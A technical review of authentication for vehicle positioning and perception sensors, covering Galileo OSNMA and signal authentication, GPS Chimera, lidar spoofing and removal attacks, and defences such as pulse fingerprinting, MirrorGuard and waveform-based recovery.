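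The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) sets the minimum tag length at 40 bits, so a random guess succeeds with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion. An adversary cannot tell whether a guess is right until the key is public, and by then the receiver should no longer accept the tag. Without that delay, 40 bits would be weak protection, because an adversary could test guesses on a fast computer. At one guess every 30 seconds, a success would take about a million years on average.

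### Why the receiver needs its own clock

Once a key is public, anyone can use it to compute a valid tag for any message. A tag is therefore evidence of origin only if it arrived before its key was released, and the receiver needs a clock to check that.

The guidelines turn this into a simple test. The receiver compares the Galileo time in the signal with its own clock, and the two must agree to within 15 seconds. Its clock must itself be within 15 seconds of true Galileo time. Together these give

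|signal time − true time| ≤ |signal time − receiver's clock| + |receiver's clock − true time| < 15 + 15 = 30 seconds,

which is the interval between a tag and its key. For receivers with poorer clocks, Galileo also sends slow tags. Fernandez Hernandez (2025), in *Galileo OSNMA*, puts the delay before their keys at 330 seconds, so each half of the test can be 165 seconds. A receiver that can't meet even this limit must not use OSNMA at all.

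Fifteen seconds is a generous allowance for an electronic clock, but the receiver needs a source of time independent of the satellites it is checking. The European Union warns that a time computed from authenticated data is not itself authenticated, and that a receiver takes a risk if it resets its clock from that time. The receiver can instead use an internal battery-powered clock or authenticated time from a network.

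If the clock is right, OSNMA establishes the origin and integrity of the navigation message, and its freshness to within about half a minute.

### OSNMA in service

Galileo's operators began exploring the idea of authenticating navigation messages in about 2013, and a receiver first computed a position from authenticated data in 2021. The service, called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), became operational on 24 July 2025. It covers the whole world, and many existing receivers need only new software to use it. The European GNSS Service Centre reported that OSNMA exceeded its minimum performance levels in the first quarter of 2026.

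ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) describes tests in the laboratory and at Jammertest, the Norwegian interference trials, in which receivers with OSNMA distinguished Galileo's own navigation message from a maliciously modified one. This is good evidence that the service works as intended outdoors, on real equipment. The tests don't show whether receivers can detect unmodified messages that arrive at the wrong time, which OSNMA was not designed to do. ESA has also monitored the service continuously since its launch, using a worldwide network of stations to check that every satellite's data can be authenticated.

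The first application designed to benefit from OSNMA was the smart tachograph, which records how long truck and bus drivers spend at the wheel. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have had to carry a smart tachograph with OSNMA since December 2025. Tachographs are hard to protect because the people with a motive to falsify the record, such as drivers who have exceeded the legal hours, may have the device within reach all day. PATROL, an EU-supported project that built OSNMA into tachographs, combined it with other anti-spoofing techniques.

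Other uses are at an earlier stage. Romania requires Galileo-authenticated positioning in its new patrol vessels, Furuno has presented a receiver that supplies authenticated timing for critical infrastructure, and the chip company Qualinx has put OSNMA into hardware for wearables and asset trackers. The centre also lists autonomous driving and drone navigation as emerging uses. However, cars and drones usually combine several satellite systems, and OSNMA currently authenticates only Galileo's messages. The Galileo programme plans to authenticate the data GPS satellites broadcast as well.

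### A genuine message with a false arrival time

OSNMA protects the satellite positions that a receiver calculates from the navigation message, but not the pseudoranges, which the receiver obtains by measuring when each signal arrives. If the pseudoranges are false, the receiver can calculate a false position for itself even when the satellite positions are authentic and it solves the position equations correctly.

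The time check is too coarse to fill this gap. Light travels 4,000 km in about 13 milliseconds, and a test that allows a 15-second discrepancy can't detect a difference that small. To catch a 3-metre error in one range by timing alone, a receiver would need an independent clock accurate to about 10 nanoseconds.

Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptography Is Not Enough*, displaced a receiver's calculated position by up to about 4,000 km without altering the contents of any navigation message. They also made a receiver report movement along a path several kilometres from its true location. The attacks worked because an authentic message does not guarantee an authentic range.

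The experiment did not defeat OSNMA directly, because the receivers did not support it. OSNMA had only just entered its public trial. Most of the signals were from GPS, and the one Galileo test used simulated signals and a displacement of 100 km. It is still fairly safe to infer that the attack would have defeated OSNMA, since a tag computed over unchanged data remains valid. A more serious limitation is that Motallebighomi and colleagues assumed a receiver with no other defences against spoofing, so they did not test whether a receiver that monitors signal power, direction or consistency with its motion sensors would have raised an alarm.

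Galileo's operators acknowledge the gap. The guidelines state that a position computed from unverified ranges "cannot be considered authenticated", and they recommend additional checks. Most are non-cryptographic checks that any receiver can use, but OSNMA also makes a new one possible. Nobody outside Galileo can predict the bits of a new tag, unlike ordinary navigation data, which repeats. Someone who relays a live signal must either wait to learn each of these bits, which adds delay, or guess them and make errors. A receiver that examines the bits closely may notice the delay or the errors, but one that checks only the tags gets no such benefit. Fernandez-Hernandez (2026) likewise states in *Beyond OSNMA* that OSNMA makes replay harder if the receiver verifies the unpredictability of these bits.

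### When the reference time is wrong

In *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025, since revised), Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested two commercial receivers and two open-source software receivers, all with OSNMA support. When an adversary could influence the source of the reference time, false signals passed the OSNMA checks and the receivers calculated false positions and times. In the test on two frequency bands, the software receivers worked as a pair, one computing the position and the other checking OSNMA.

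The failure was in the assumption that the receiver's clock was independent of the adversary. The time check shows only that the signal and the clock agree, so it can pass when both give the same wrong time. Nobody broke a hash, forged a signature or found an unreleased key. In a comparison test with a correct reference time, a commercial receiver rejected an old signal before OSNMA processing began.

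These results are stronger than the 2022 ones because the receivers were actually running OSNMA, but they are also narrower because the adversary must influence both the radio signal and the clock. Wang and colleagues ran the tests in a controlled setting and reported the problem to the two manufacturers and the Galileo service centre.

Most of the remedies are ordinary engineering. A receiver should take its time from a trusted source and switch off OSNMA authentication if it has none, because a successful check is worthless without trusted time. It should also reject implausible backward jumps in its clock, since the false times in these tests were always in the past, for which the keys were already public. If a host computer can set the receiver's clock, the receiver should require proof that the computer has permission.

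An internal clock has a maintenance cost. If it may be wrong by at most *B* seconds and drifts by *d* seconds a day, it can run without correction for about

*N* = *B*/*d* days.

With *B* = 15 seconds and a drift of half a second a day, the interval is 30 days. Reducing *B* to 5 seconds leaves an adversary less room but cuts the interval to 10 days, which could be awkward for a vehicle that spends the winter in a garage. A better oscillator lengthens the interval but costs more.

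Wang and colleagues also suggest changing Galileo so that its keys depend on the region. At present all the satellites release the same key at the same time, so one released key covers signals for anywhere on Earth. With regional keys, the same weakness would allow false positions only within one region. This would limit the damage but would not correct a receiver's clock if it is wrong.

### Encrypting the code that measures distance

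Range authentication protects the arrival time more directly. The code a receiver uses to measure range is normally public. If part of it is secret until after the broadcast, nobody else can generate the right signal in advance. The receiver records the signal and checks the recording once it receives the secret.

Galileo's Signal Authentication Service (SAS) uses the E6-C signal, whose code Galileo is starting to encrypt. The original 2017 plan was a paid service in which each receiver would hold a private key that manufacturers would have had to protect in every device they sold. The current design is free and puts no secret in the receiver, because it reuses the keys that OSNMA will release anyway.

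The operator knows the encrypted code before the satellites transmit it. It takes short pieces of that code, encrypts them a second time with keys derived from future OSNMA keys, and publishes the resulting files, called re-encrypted code sequences. The receiver then proceeds in four steps:

1. It downloads the files before the journey.
2. At the chosen moment it records a few tens of milliseconds of the E6-C signal.
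3. It waits for OSNMA to release the matching key *Kⱼ*, hashes this key to obtain a decryption key, and unlocks its copy of the code.
4. It compares the unlocked code with the recording. A clear correlation peak shows that the encrypted signal was present, and the position of the peak gives the range.

A forger cannot use the published files until the key is released, and by then the receiver has already recorded the signal. The operator also signs the files so that nobody can substitute false ones.

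Fernandez-Hernandez, Winkel and colleagues (2026), in *Prototyping Galileo Signal Authentication Service*, calculate how much data a receiver needs if it checks its position every 30 seconds with ten satellites in view. Each check uses about 51 kilobytes of downloaded code, or 147.5 megabytes a day, and each recording takes another 200 kilobytes. The receiver can work offline for up to seven days, which would require storing about a gigabyte of code at that rate. The result arrives at least a few seconds after the recording. The receiver also needs an antenna and radio hardware for the E6 band, so a device without them can't be upgraded through software alone. As with OSNMA, it needs a trusted reference time.

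The rollout is well behind that of OSNMA. Galileo has permanently encrypted E6-C on two satellites since 3 December 2025, but a full position needs at least four authenticated ranges. Terris-Gallego, Sarda-Marti and colleagues used *SASlib*, an open-source library for the service, to process encrypted signals recorded during a test in June 2025. The correlation peaks appeared at the expected delays and matched those from reference equipment. They present this as a check that the whole chain works, and do not report how often it fails.

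EUSPA, the EU's space agency, says in *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* that Galileo will encrypt the signal on the rest of the constellation during 2026, except on three early satellites. In Fernandez-Hernandez's timetable, the service starts in early 2027. The schedule has slipped before; the first stage was originally due in 2024.

### How much a secret code can secure

*Spoofing Missed-Detection Bounds for PRF GNSS Ranging Authentication Under AWGN Models* (Anderson, 2025) calculates how much protection such a code gives. Anderson works for Xona Space Systems, which is developing its own authenticated navigation signals, but the analysis applies directly to Galileo.

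The assurance depends heavily on what the adversary can do. Someone who has to guess the secret code gets each element right only half the time, and over thousands of elements the correlation averages out to zero. With 400 milliseconds of E6-C, the chance that a receiver accepts such a guess falls below 2⁻¹²⁸, even when reception is very poor. A receiver that checks 8 milliseconds every 30 seconds, as in the storage example above, would need 25 minutes to collect that much signal. The published files can cover up to 16 milliseconds of every 200, which would cut the time to five seconds. Most users can accept much weaker assurance than 2⁻¹²⁸, and stronger reception also shortens the time. How strongly a range is authenticated therefore depends on how much signal the receiver has checked and how good the reception was.

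The protection is weaker against an attacker who receives the secret code as the satellite broadcasts it and retransmits it. The code arrives below the noise level, so copying it accurately takes good receiving equipment, and copying also adds a delay. If the equipment is good enough, cryptography no longer protects the receiver. Anderson writes that "cryptography is not useful for protecting against delays". The only remaining defences are the receiver's ability to reject late signals using a clock that doesn't depend on the satellites, and the chance that the authorities will find the attacker's equipment.

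Motallebighomi and colleagues concluded more broadly that their method makes any cryptographic authentication useless. Their tests used conventional signals with public codes, so they provide no direct evidence about an encrypted code. Anderson's analysis supports a narrower claim, that a secret code stops an adversary who generates signals from public information and makes copying live signals harder but not impossible.

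### GPS Chimera and the NTS-3 satellite

The United States is testing a different design for GPS. Chimera, short for Chips-Message Robust Authentication, replaces small parts of the public code with secret markers. The markers barely weaken the correlation, so the receiver can track the signal as usual. The receiver also records the signal, and when it later learns where the markers were and what they contained, it checks the recording for them. Chimera also signs the navigation message, so it authenticates both the message and the range.

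The marker keys can reach the receiver through a slow channel or a fast one. The slow channel delivers them in the navigation message, and each check covers about three minutes. The fast channel shortens this to about six seconds but requires a separate data link. A truck on a mobile network could use the fast channel, while a ship in mid-ocean without a satellite data link would have to use the slow one.

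The US Air Force Research Laboratory included Chimera on Navigation Technology Satellite-3 (NTS-3), an experimental satellite launched on 12 August 2025 (AFRL, 2025). Engineers can change its signals after launch by reprogramming the satellite, its ground system and its test receivers, whereas similar upgrades to earlier GPS satellites required new hardware. NTS-3 is not part of the GPS service, which is expected to offer Chimera later. Xona broadcast its first signal with a similar kind of marking in July 2025.

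### What a check every 30 seconds means for a car

A car on a main road at 25 metres per second, or 90 km/h, travels

25 m/s × 30 s = 750 metres

between one check and the next. With firm braking, at about 7 m/s², it could stop in roughly 45 metres. Between two checks, then, the planner makes many decisions that no authentication result covers yet.

| Service | What it authenticates | Time between checks | Distance at 25 m/s | Status |
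|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSNMA | Message | 30 s | 750 m | Operational since July 2025 |
| Galileo SAS | Range, with OSNMA for the message | 30 s | 750 m | In testing, service planned for early 2027 |
| Chimera, slow channel | Message and range | About 3 min | 4.5 km | Experimental |
| Chimera, fast channel | Message and range | About 6 s | 150 m | Experimental |
| Second-generation Galileo | Message and range | Targets of under 60 s and under 10 s | Under 1.5 km and under 250 m | Planned |

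The interval in the table matters less for OSNMA than for range checks. Satellites repeat the same orbit and clock data, so data that passed a check half a minute ago is usually still good. A range goes out of date almost at once because the car moves. A successful range check confirms where the car was when it made the recording, and even if the result takes only three seconds, the car is 75 metres further on by then.

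Motion sensors can partly cover the interval. A constant accelerometer error of 0.05 m/s² grows to a position error of 22.5 metres in 30 seconds. That is accurate enough to expose a false position that jumps by half a kilometre, but not one that drifts into the next lane. A shorter interval would help a great deal, because the error grows with the square of the time. *Galileo Second Generation Authentication Capabilities* (Caparra, 2026) lists two targets for the next satellites, an interval of under 10 seconds and range authentication that needs no connection to the ground.

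A failed check is difficult to interpret because the spoofing may have begun just before the recording or almost 30 seconds earlier. The planner may therefore have to reconsider up to 750 metres of driving. Even the faster services will report only after the event. The European Union's comparison of Galileo's services lists real-time authentication only for the encrypted service it reserves for governments.

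### An authentic signal is not a correct position

Authentication establishes where a signal came from. It does not provide what navigation engineers call integrity, which concerns whether the position is correct, because an authentic signal can lead to a wrong position even without an adversary.

An authenticated message can come from a faulty satellite. OSNMA authenticates a satellite's message whether Galileo has marked its signal as healthy or unhealthy. This is sensible because warnings about faulty satellites also need authentication. But a planner that takes "authenticated" to mean "safe to use" could rely on a satellite that its operator has told users to avoid.

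The signal's path can also cause range errors. If a tall building blocks the direct signal, the receiver may pick up a reflection that has travelled 60 metres further. The message is genuine and the secret code is correct, so both OSNMA and SAS can succeed even though the range is 60 metres too long. Charged particles in the upper atmosphere also delay genuine signals, and receivers correct for this only approximately. Conversely, a receiver with no authentication will usually give a good position under an open sky if nobody is interfering with the signal.

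The European Union's terms of use for OSNMA offer no warranty that a position is authentic, since that depends on how the manufacturer built the receiver, and the Galileo programme currently has no plans to certify receivers. The terms also prohibit using OSNMA for any purpose that affects human safety unless a certified or otherwise legally approved system complements it. A company that wants to use OSNMA to help steer a driverless car would have to supply that system itself.

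## False echoes in lidar and attempts to authenticate the returning pulse

Authentication seems easier for a lidar than for a satellite navigation receiver, because a lidar only has to recognise its own light rather than a signal that someone else transmits, and it can do so without certificates or a shared clock. Early automotive lidars didn't check whether the light they received was their own. Many newer ones do, but their makers added the feature to prevent interference between neighbouring lidars, not to stop attackers.

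### How a lidar accepts an echo

Direct time-of-flight lidar, the most common kind, calculates distance *d* from the echo's delay *t* (*d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light), so an error of one nanosecond in *t* changes *d* by 15 cm. It takes the direction from where the laser was pointing, so a false arrival time can move a point nearer or farther along that line but not sideways.

To detect objects 200 metres away, a lidar must accept light for 2 × 200 m ÷ *c*, or about 1.3 microseconds, after each pulse. Its detector measures the light's brightness and arrival time, neither of which identifies the laser that produced it. As Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, any light that arrives during this period looks like a legitimate echo.

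A strong return is no more likely to be genuine than a weak one. A wall scatters a laser pulse in all directions, so the lidar catches only a tiny part of it, whereas a beam aimed straight at the lidar loses far less. Rezaei, Hussein and Moazeni (2022) calculate in *Secure FMCW LiDAR Systems with Frequency Encryption* that at 60 metres, with equally powerful lasers, the direct beam could be about ten million times stronger than the true echo. Many lidars keep only the strongest return, so a false pulse can displace the true echo.

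Researchers distinguish two effects on object-detection software. In object injection, false points make the detector report a car or a wall that isn't there. In object removal, the points on a real object disappear or scatter, so the detector misses it. Injection is a form of spoofing, while removal is often closer to jamming, although the lidar may still deliver a full cloud of mostly random points.

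### From one lidar model to nine

The first published attack, in 2015, could create false points only farther from the lidar than the attacker's equipment. Later teams overcame that restriction and raised the number of false points from about 10 to 200, but nearly all of them tested only the Velodyne VLP-16. They also assumed, without demonstrating it, that an attacker could arrange the points in any pattern.

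In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested these assumptions on nine lidar models. On the VLP-16, they injected more than 6,000 points and produced recognisable shapes of a car and a person. They could not control the pattern this way on any other model. One older lidar fires two lasers at once, so false points appeared in pairs at the same distance. The newer models had timing randomisation or pulse fingerprinting.

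A lidar with timing randomisation fires at slightly unpredictable moments. An outsider who doesn't know when a pulse left can't control the delay *t* between that pulse and the false echo. An error of Δ*t* moves the false point by *c*Δ*t*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. On the five models with this feature, the standard deviation of the resulting scatter ranged from 1.5 to 110 metres, which is enough to break up the outline of a car.

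Removing points doesn't require a precise pattern, and it also worked on newer lidars. In one physical test, five real cars in front of a lidar went undetected for more than ten seconds. One of the newer models lost very few points, but only because the team had no suitable laser at its unusual wavelength, so the result isn't evidence that the model can resist the attack.

Sato and colleagues then put the measured effects into a driving simulator, where Baidu's Apollo software approached a stationary car at 40 km/h. When the attack began early enough, the simulated vehicle hit the car in all ten trials with a timing-randomised lidar and in none with a fingerprinted one. They nevertheless rate timing randomisation as highly effective against both injection and removal, which seems generous for removal given the collisions.

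They also ran simulated injections against one detector design trained on five different datasets. With timing randomisation, the injections succeeded on average 10% of the time against the version trained on Apollo's data and 100% of the time against the version trained on the public nuScenes dataset. The nuScenes version could recognise a vehicle from as few as ten points, so it was hard to hide a real car from it but easy to make it detect a false one. The Apollo version had the opposite weakness. Tuning a detector to miss fewer cars may therefore make injection easier.

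The nine lidar models did not include coherent lidars, which work differently, or the proprietary lidars in Waymo's robotaxis. The lidars were stationary and no more than 10 metres from the source of the false light.

### A car at 60 km/h

Before 2025, nobody had published an attack on a lidar moving faster than about 5 km/h. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested attacks on a car travelling at up to 60 km/h, starting from as far as 110 metres away. A person drove the car along a private road towards a pedestrian standing two metres from the lane, and the team checked whether software would have detected the pedestrian.

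Removal was no less effective at higher speed. The table gives the results at 60 km/h for one lidar with timing randomisation and one with fingerprinting, along with how often the detector missed the pedestrian without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Timing randomisation: attack success | Missed without attack | Fingerprinting: attack success | Missed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
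| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |

The braking distance at 60 km/h is about 20 metres, excluding reaction time, so the evidence against the timing-randomised lidar is strong. The fingerprinted lidar is harder to judge at 20–30 metres, because its detector missed the pedestrian about as often without an attack as with one, so the 50% figure may not reflect the attack at all. The attack's effect is clear at longer distances. The earlier finding that fingerprinting prevented every simulated collision depended on false pulses rarely matching the fingerprint, but an attack adapted to these lidars matched it much more often.

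Software drove the vehicle only in slower tests with an older lidar. During an attack at 5 km/h, the vehicle crashed into an inflatable car that it had stopped for when there was no attack. At 15 km/h, it stopped for a nonexistent wall and stayed stopped throughout the attack. The road was also straight and flat, and Sato and colleagues acknowledge that their equipment was costly and that private robotaxis may have their own defences. They advise developers to check continually whether the lidar data is usable and to make the vehicle respond safely when it isn't, for example by slowing down.

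### False points and the vehicle's own position

Many vehicles and robots also use lidar to work out where they are. In a method called scan matching, software looks for the rotation **R** and shift **s** that best align the newest points **p***ᵢ* with corresponding points **q***ᵢ* from earlier scans, for example by minimising

Σ |**R****p***ᵢ* + **s** − **q***ᵢ*|².

The best rotation and shift give an estimate of how the vehicle has moved. Each pair of points affects this estimate, so enough false points can make it wrong. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces how such an error can lead to a wrong position, then to a wrong plan, and finally to the vehicle leaving the road.

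*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attack on scan matching could succeed in streets and rooms with many walls and corners. Earlier attacks had worked mainly in open places, which suggested that the many genuine points in these settings would hold the position estimate in place. In simulations of three localisation programs, based on recorded data from a university campus, the new attack produced a position error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for an earlier method. The 3-metre threshold is demanding, because an error of 0.29 metres may take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road.

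In an indoor physical test, again using the VLP-16 lidar, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against all three programs. However, the team produced the 100 runs per program by reprocessing recorded data with different random settings, so they are not 100 separate attacks. Nagata and colleagues say that newer lidars with timing randomisation or fingerprinting may limit the attack.

They also propose a defence called ISD-SLAM, which compares the movement estimated from lidar with an estimate from inertial sensors and wheel rotation. False light doesn't affect either of these. The software calculates

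*D* = *w*₁*E*_direction + *w*₂*E*_speed,

where the two *E* terms measure the disagreement in direction and speed, and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set how much each counts. If *D* exceeds a limit, the vehicle discards the lidar position and relies on its motion sensors. When the attack ends, it restarts scan matching and joins the new path to the old one.

In simulation, 96% of the alarms were correct and the system detected 97% of the spoofing-induced errors. However, the motion sensors can replace lidar only briefly. With the accelerometer error of 0.05 m/s² used in earlier examples, and without wheel data, the position error reaches 0.29 metres after √(2 × 0.29/0.05) ≈ 3.4 seconds. ISD-SLAM also joins the two paths by assuming that the vehicle kept a constant velocity between the alarm and the restart, which would be wrong if the planner braked in response to the alarm. Choosing good weights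 for an unfamiliar route also remains difficult.

### Pulse fingerprinting

Pulse fingerprinting checks whether returning light came from the lidar's own laser. For each measurement, the lidar generates a random value, encodes it in the outgoing light, keeps a copy and accepts only echoes that match. The value serves much the same purpose as the nonce in a challenge to a signing device, except that the object being measured holds no key and only reflects the light. A match is evidence of that pulse's origin and freshness, but it can't prevent malicious firmware in the lidar from altering the measurement afterward.

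Manufacturers don't publish the details, but current products probably encode the fingerprint in the interval between two pulses. The lidar can distinguish only a limited number of intervals, so a false pair sometimes matches by chance. An attacker would have practically no chance of guessing a 128-bit authentication tag. Sato and colleagues tested nine lidars and found that about 100 false points got past one commercial fingerprint. The fingerprint hardly helped against injection, because some detectors need very few points to report an object, but it cut the success of removal attacks by 63% on average.

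A longer fingerprint would be harder to match, but eye safety limits the total laser power. If *N* pulses share the power that one pulse used to have, each has 1/*N* of it. The strength of an echo falls with the square of distance, so the range falls to

*d*_max/√*N*.

A lidar that can detect objects at 200 metres with one pulse would detect them at only 100 metres if it split the same power among four pulses. Lasers at wavelengths that are safer for the eye, such as 1,550 nanometres, would allow more power to divide among the pulses.

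The chip that Nonaka and colleagues at Keio University presented in October 2026 makes the fingerprint harder to match without adding a third pulse. Each pair has a random interval Δ*t* and a random ratio of brightness *r* = *A*₁/*A*₂. The receiver measures both and accepts the echo only if

|Δ*t*_measured − Δ*t*| ≤ *τ* and |*r*_measured − *r*| ≤ *ε*,

where *τ* and *ε* are small tolerances. Suppose a random false pair has a one-in-ten chance of matching the interval and, independently, a one-in-ten chance of matching the ratio. It then passes both checks only once in a hundred attempts.

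The brightness check works even though a dark coat returns much less light than a white van. Both pulses hit the same object within a fraction of a microsecond, so the object weakens them by the same factor *α*, and

*αA*₁/*αA*₂ = *A*₁/*A*₂.

This holds only while the receiver responds in proportion to the light. Very bright light can saturate the receiver and make the measured ratio wrong.

Measuring brightness normally uses extra power because the converter that turns the signal into numbers has to run all the time. Useful pulses are present for less than 1% of that time, so the Keio chip takes only three samples around each peak, which cut the converter's power use by 99%. The receiving circuits use 3.1 milliwatts per channel, 60% less than the comparison design. The prototype's range was 120 metres for a highly reflective target but only 50 metres for a dark one, which the team attributes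 to losses in its optics.

Nonaka and colleagues tested the idea against a removal attack on a pedestrian 40 metres away. The fingerprint raised the share of correct measurements under attack from zero to 73%, and the pedestrian reappeared in the point cloud. In the 2025 road tests, fooling a detector completely seemed to require removing at least 95% of a pedestrian's points, so keeping 73% could make a real difference.

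The result is preliminary. The team scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths, recorded the data and applied the brightness test afterwards, rather than on the chip. The experiment took place indoors, and 27% of the measurements remained wrong. The team tested only the original removal attack, not the version adapted to fingerprinted lidars.

### Relays and mirrors

A fingerprint doesn't protect against a relay, because relayed light carries the correct fingerprint. Nonaka and colleagues say relays would require a separate defence. If the fingerprint is unpredictable, nobody can reproduce it before receiving it, so a relay can't make an object appear closer than the relaying equipment. The 2015 attack had the same limit.

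A mirror can redirect a lidar's light without any electronics. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) introduced attacks in which reflective surfaces add objects to a lidar's view or hide real ones. If the light travels 10 metres to a mirror and another 8 metres to a parked car, the lidar records the car as 18 metres away, in the direction of the mirror. The pulse is the lidar's own and the measured travel time is correct, but the recorded position is wrong because the lidar calculates it as if the light had travelled in a straight line.

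*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for the physical signs of such a reflection. Every line from the lidar to the phantom passes through the mirror's surface, and the mirror is opaque, so the lidar couldn't have seen a real object there. The light also reflects off the mirror on the way out and again on the way back, so if the mirror reflects 90% of the light each time, the echo has 81% of its normal strength. Dark objects are common and also return dim echoes, so the software uses dimness only to confirm the geometric signs.

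On nine recordings of a real mirror attack, the software removed 96.31% of the phantom's points and kept 99.99% of the others. In simulated drives, it prevented the vehicle from stopping for a phantom and being hit from behind by a following car, both of which happened without it. It works with existing lidars and takes an average of 59 milliseconds per scan on an ordinary processor, but Bouferroum and colleagues designed it only for stationary, flat mirrors that add an object. It doesn't address mirrors that hide an object or the effects of bad weather.

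### Coherent and randomly modulated lidar

Frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) lidar doesn't time separate pulses. It shines a continuous beam whose frequency rises at a known rate *γ*, called the chirp rate, and mixes the returning light with light from the same laser. An echo that returns after *t* seconds has a lower frequency than the light now leaving, and the difference is

*f* = *γt*.

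The distance is *d* = *cf*/(2*γ*). If the frequency rises by 1 gigahertz in 100 microseconds, an object at 60 metres produces a frequency difference of 4 megahertz. A moving object shifts the frequency too, so the lidar can also measure speed.

Frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) lidar is coherent: it detects only light that keeps a fixed relationship with its own laser. Sunlight has no such relationship, and two lasers of the same type can differ by 125 gigahertz, far more than the frequency differences the receiver looks for. The measurement itself therefore provides protection without a separate check. This protection is incomplete, because Rezaei and colleagues found in a computer simulation that an adversary could spoof an FMCW lidar with a fixed chirp rate. They propose varying the rate at random, which is again a kind of fingerprint.

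They relied on simulation because no suitable product was on sale in 2022. Hannam (2026) reports that Aeva already offers long-range FMCW lidars for cars and plans full production of another model in 2027, so researchers could now test the result on real hardware.

Waymo engineers describe the drawbacks of coherent lidar in *Coherent lidar for ride-hailing autonomous vehicles* (Piggott, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). It needs several watts of laser power and specialised processing chips. Basic FMCW also can't separate several echoes from one beam, which is a problem in spray or foliage. Scanning is also difficult because the beam has to be narrow and the lidar keeps turning while the light is in flight. At ten rotations per second, the outgoing and returning beams are about 4 millimetres apart at 100 metres and 17 millimetres at 200 metres. The beam in their example has a radius of 10 millimetres,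 so a spinning design becomes impractical much beyond 100 metres.

Piggott and colleagues call coherent lidar nearly immune to interference from other lidars, but *Mid-infrared laser chaos lidar* (2025) warns that FMCW lidars can interfere with each other when their chirps are similar. Both can be true if most other lidars use different enough chirps, but an adversary would choose a similar one.

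Other designs vary the light continuously in a random pattern and find the echo by correlating the returning light with that pattern, as a satellite navigation receiver does with its code. Some generate the pattern electronically, while chaos lidars use the laser's own irregular output. *Polarization-Multiplexed Chaotic LiDAR Based on a VCSEL with Delayed Orthogonal Feedback* (2026) reports centimetre resolution and strong resistance to interference. As with navigation codes, a pattern that follows a published rule protects against accidental interference but not against an attacker who can generate the same pattern.

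### Recovering the scene

A planner can respond to a spoofing alarm, but it still needs data showing whether a pedestrian is ahead. The defences differ considerably in how much of the true scene they preserve.

| Defence | What it does | Does it preserve or restore real points? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing randomisation | Scatters injected points | No | Removal |
| Pulse fingerprinting | Rejects pulses that don't match | Partly | Chance matches, relays, mirrors |
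| Coherent lidar | Ignores light from unrelated lasers | Yes, unless the light matches or damages the receiver | Predictable chirps |
| Checks on the point cloud | Raise an alarm | No | Real echoes already lost |
| ISD-SLAM | Replaces the position estimate | No, only the vehicle's position | Drift after a few seconds |
| MirrorGuard | Deletes phantom points | Leaves nearly all in place | Hidden objects, other kinds of mirror |
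| Waveform recovery | Separates echoes from false light | Yes, for most vehicles tested | Needs raw sensor data |

Checks on the point cloud look for physical inconsistencies. A solid car should block the lidar's view of whatever is behind it, and it shouldn't appear from nowhere between one scan and the next. Several such checks were designed on the assumption that an attacker could inject only a few hundred points, too few to imitate a nearby car completely. The nine-lidar study showed that this assumption is false for the VLP-16. Removal attacks on newer lidars are easier to notice because they leave a patch of random points. But by then the lidar has discarded the true echoes, so software with access only to the point cloud can't recover the hidden car, although a camera might still show it.

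Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, tested two standard noise filters on jammed point clouds. Both removed some of the random points, but neither recovered an object. The team therefore used the full waveform, a record of the brightness of incoming light at each moment after a pulse. Most lidars pick the strongest peak in this record and discard the rest, but during an attack the true echo is usually still there as a weaker peak.

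Many modern lidars measure several directions at once, which helps distinguish an attacker's light from true echoes. Light from an outside source spreads across the whole sensor and produces the same pattern in every receiver, while true echoes differ because each beam hits something different. A neural network called PULSAR-Net uses this difference to mark the parts of each waveform that belong to the attack. The software then suppresses those parts and takes the strongest remaining peak as the echo. In simulated attacks on such a lidar, the network recovered 82% to 90% of the points, while subtracting the average waveform recovered less than half.

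The team trained the network entirely on simulated attacks, then tested it on a real lidar built with a major supplier to output waveforms. The network recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles when the lidar was stationary and 73% when it was moving at up to 30.5 km/h. The second figure is a share of vehicles, so it isn't comparable with the Keio chip's 73%, which is a share of individual measurements. The driving tests included no attack-free recordings for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the missing vehicles the detector would have missed without an attack.

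PULSAR-Net is fast enough for driving when it runs on a powerful graphics card, where it processes about 32 scans a second. Access to the data is probably the bigger obstacle, because the method needs waveforms and most commercial lidars output only finished points. A software update to the vehicle can't retrieve the missing waveforms, so a carmaker that wants this kind of recovery has to arrange it with the lidar's manufacturer.

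## Sensors that sign their readings and prove what software they run

Checks on incoming light or radio waves protect the measurement itself. Once a sensor has turned the signal into a number, cryptography can protect that number on its way to the planner, provided the device has a key that nobody else can use. Saroiu and Wolman made an early case for sensors that sign their readings in *I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message* (2010). Phone users could already fabricate readings easily, and some had reasons to do so, such as faking their location.

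### Where to keep the key

A signing key stored in an ordinary file gives little protection, because malware that takes over the operating system can copy it and sign false readings from anywhere. Device makers therefore keep keys in hardware, and the hardware they choose affects how early in its route the data can be protected.

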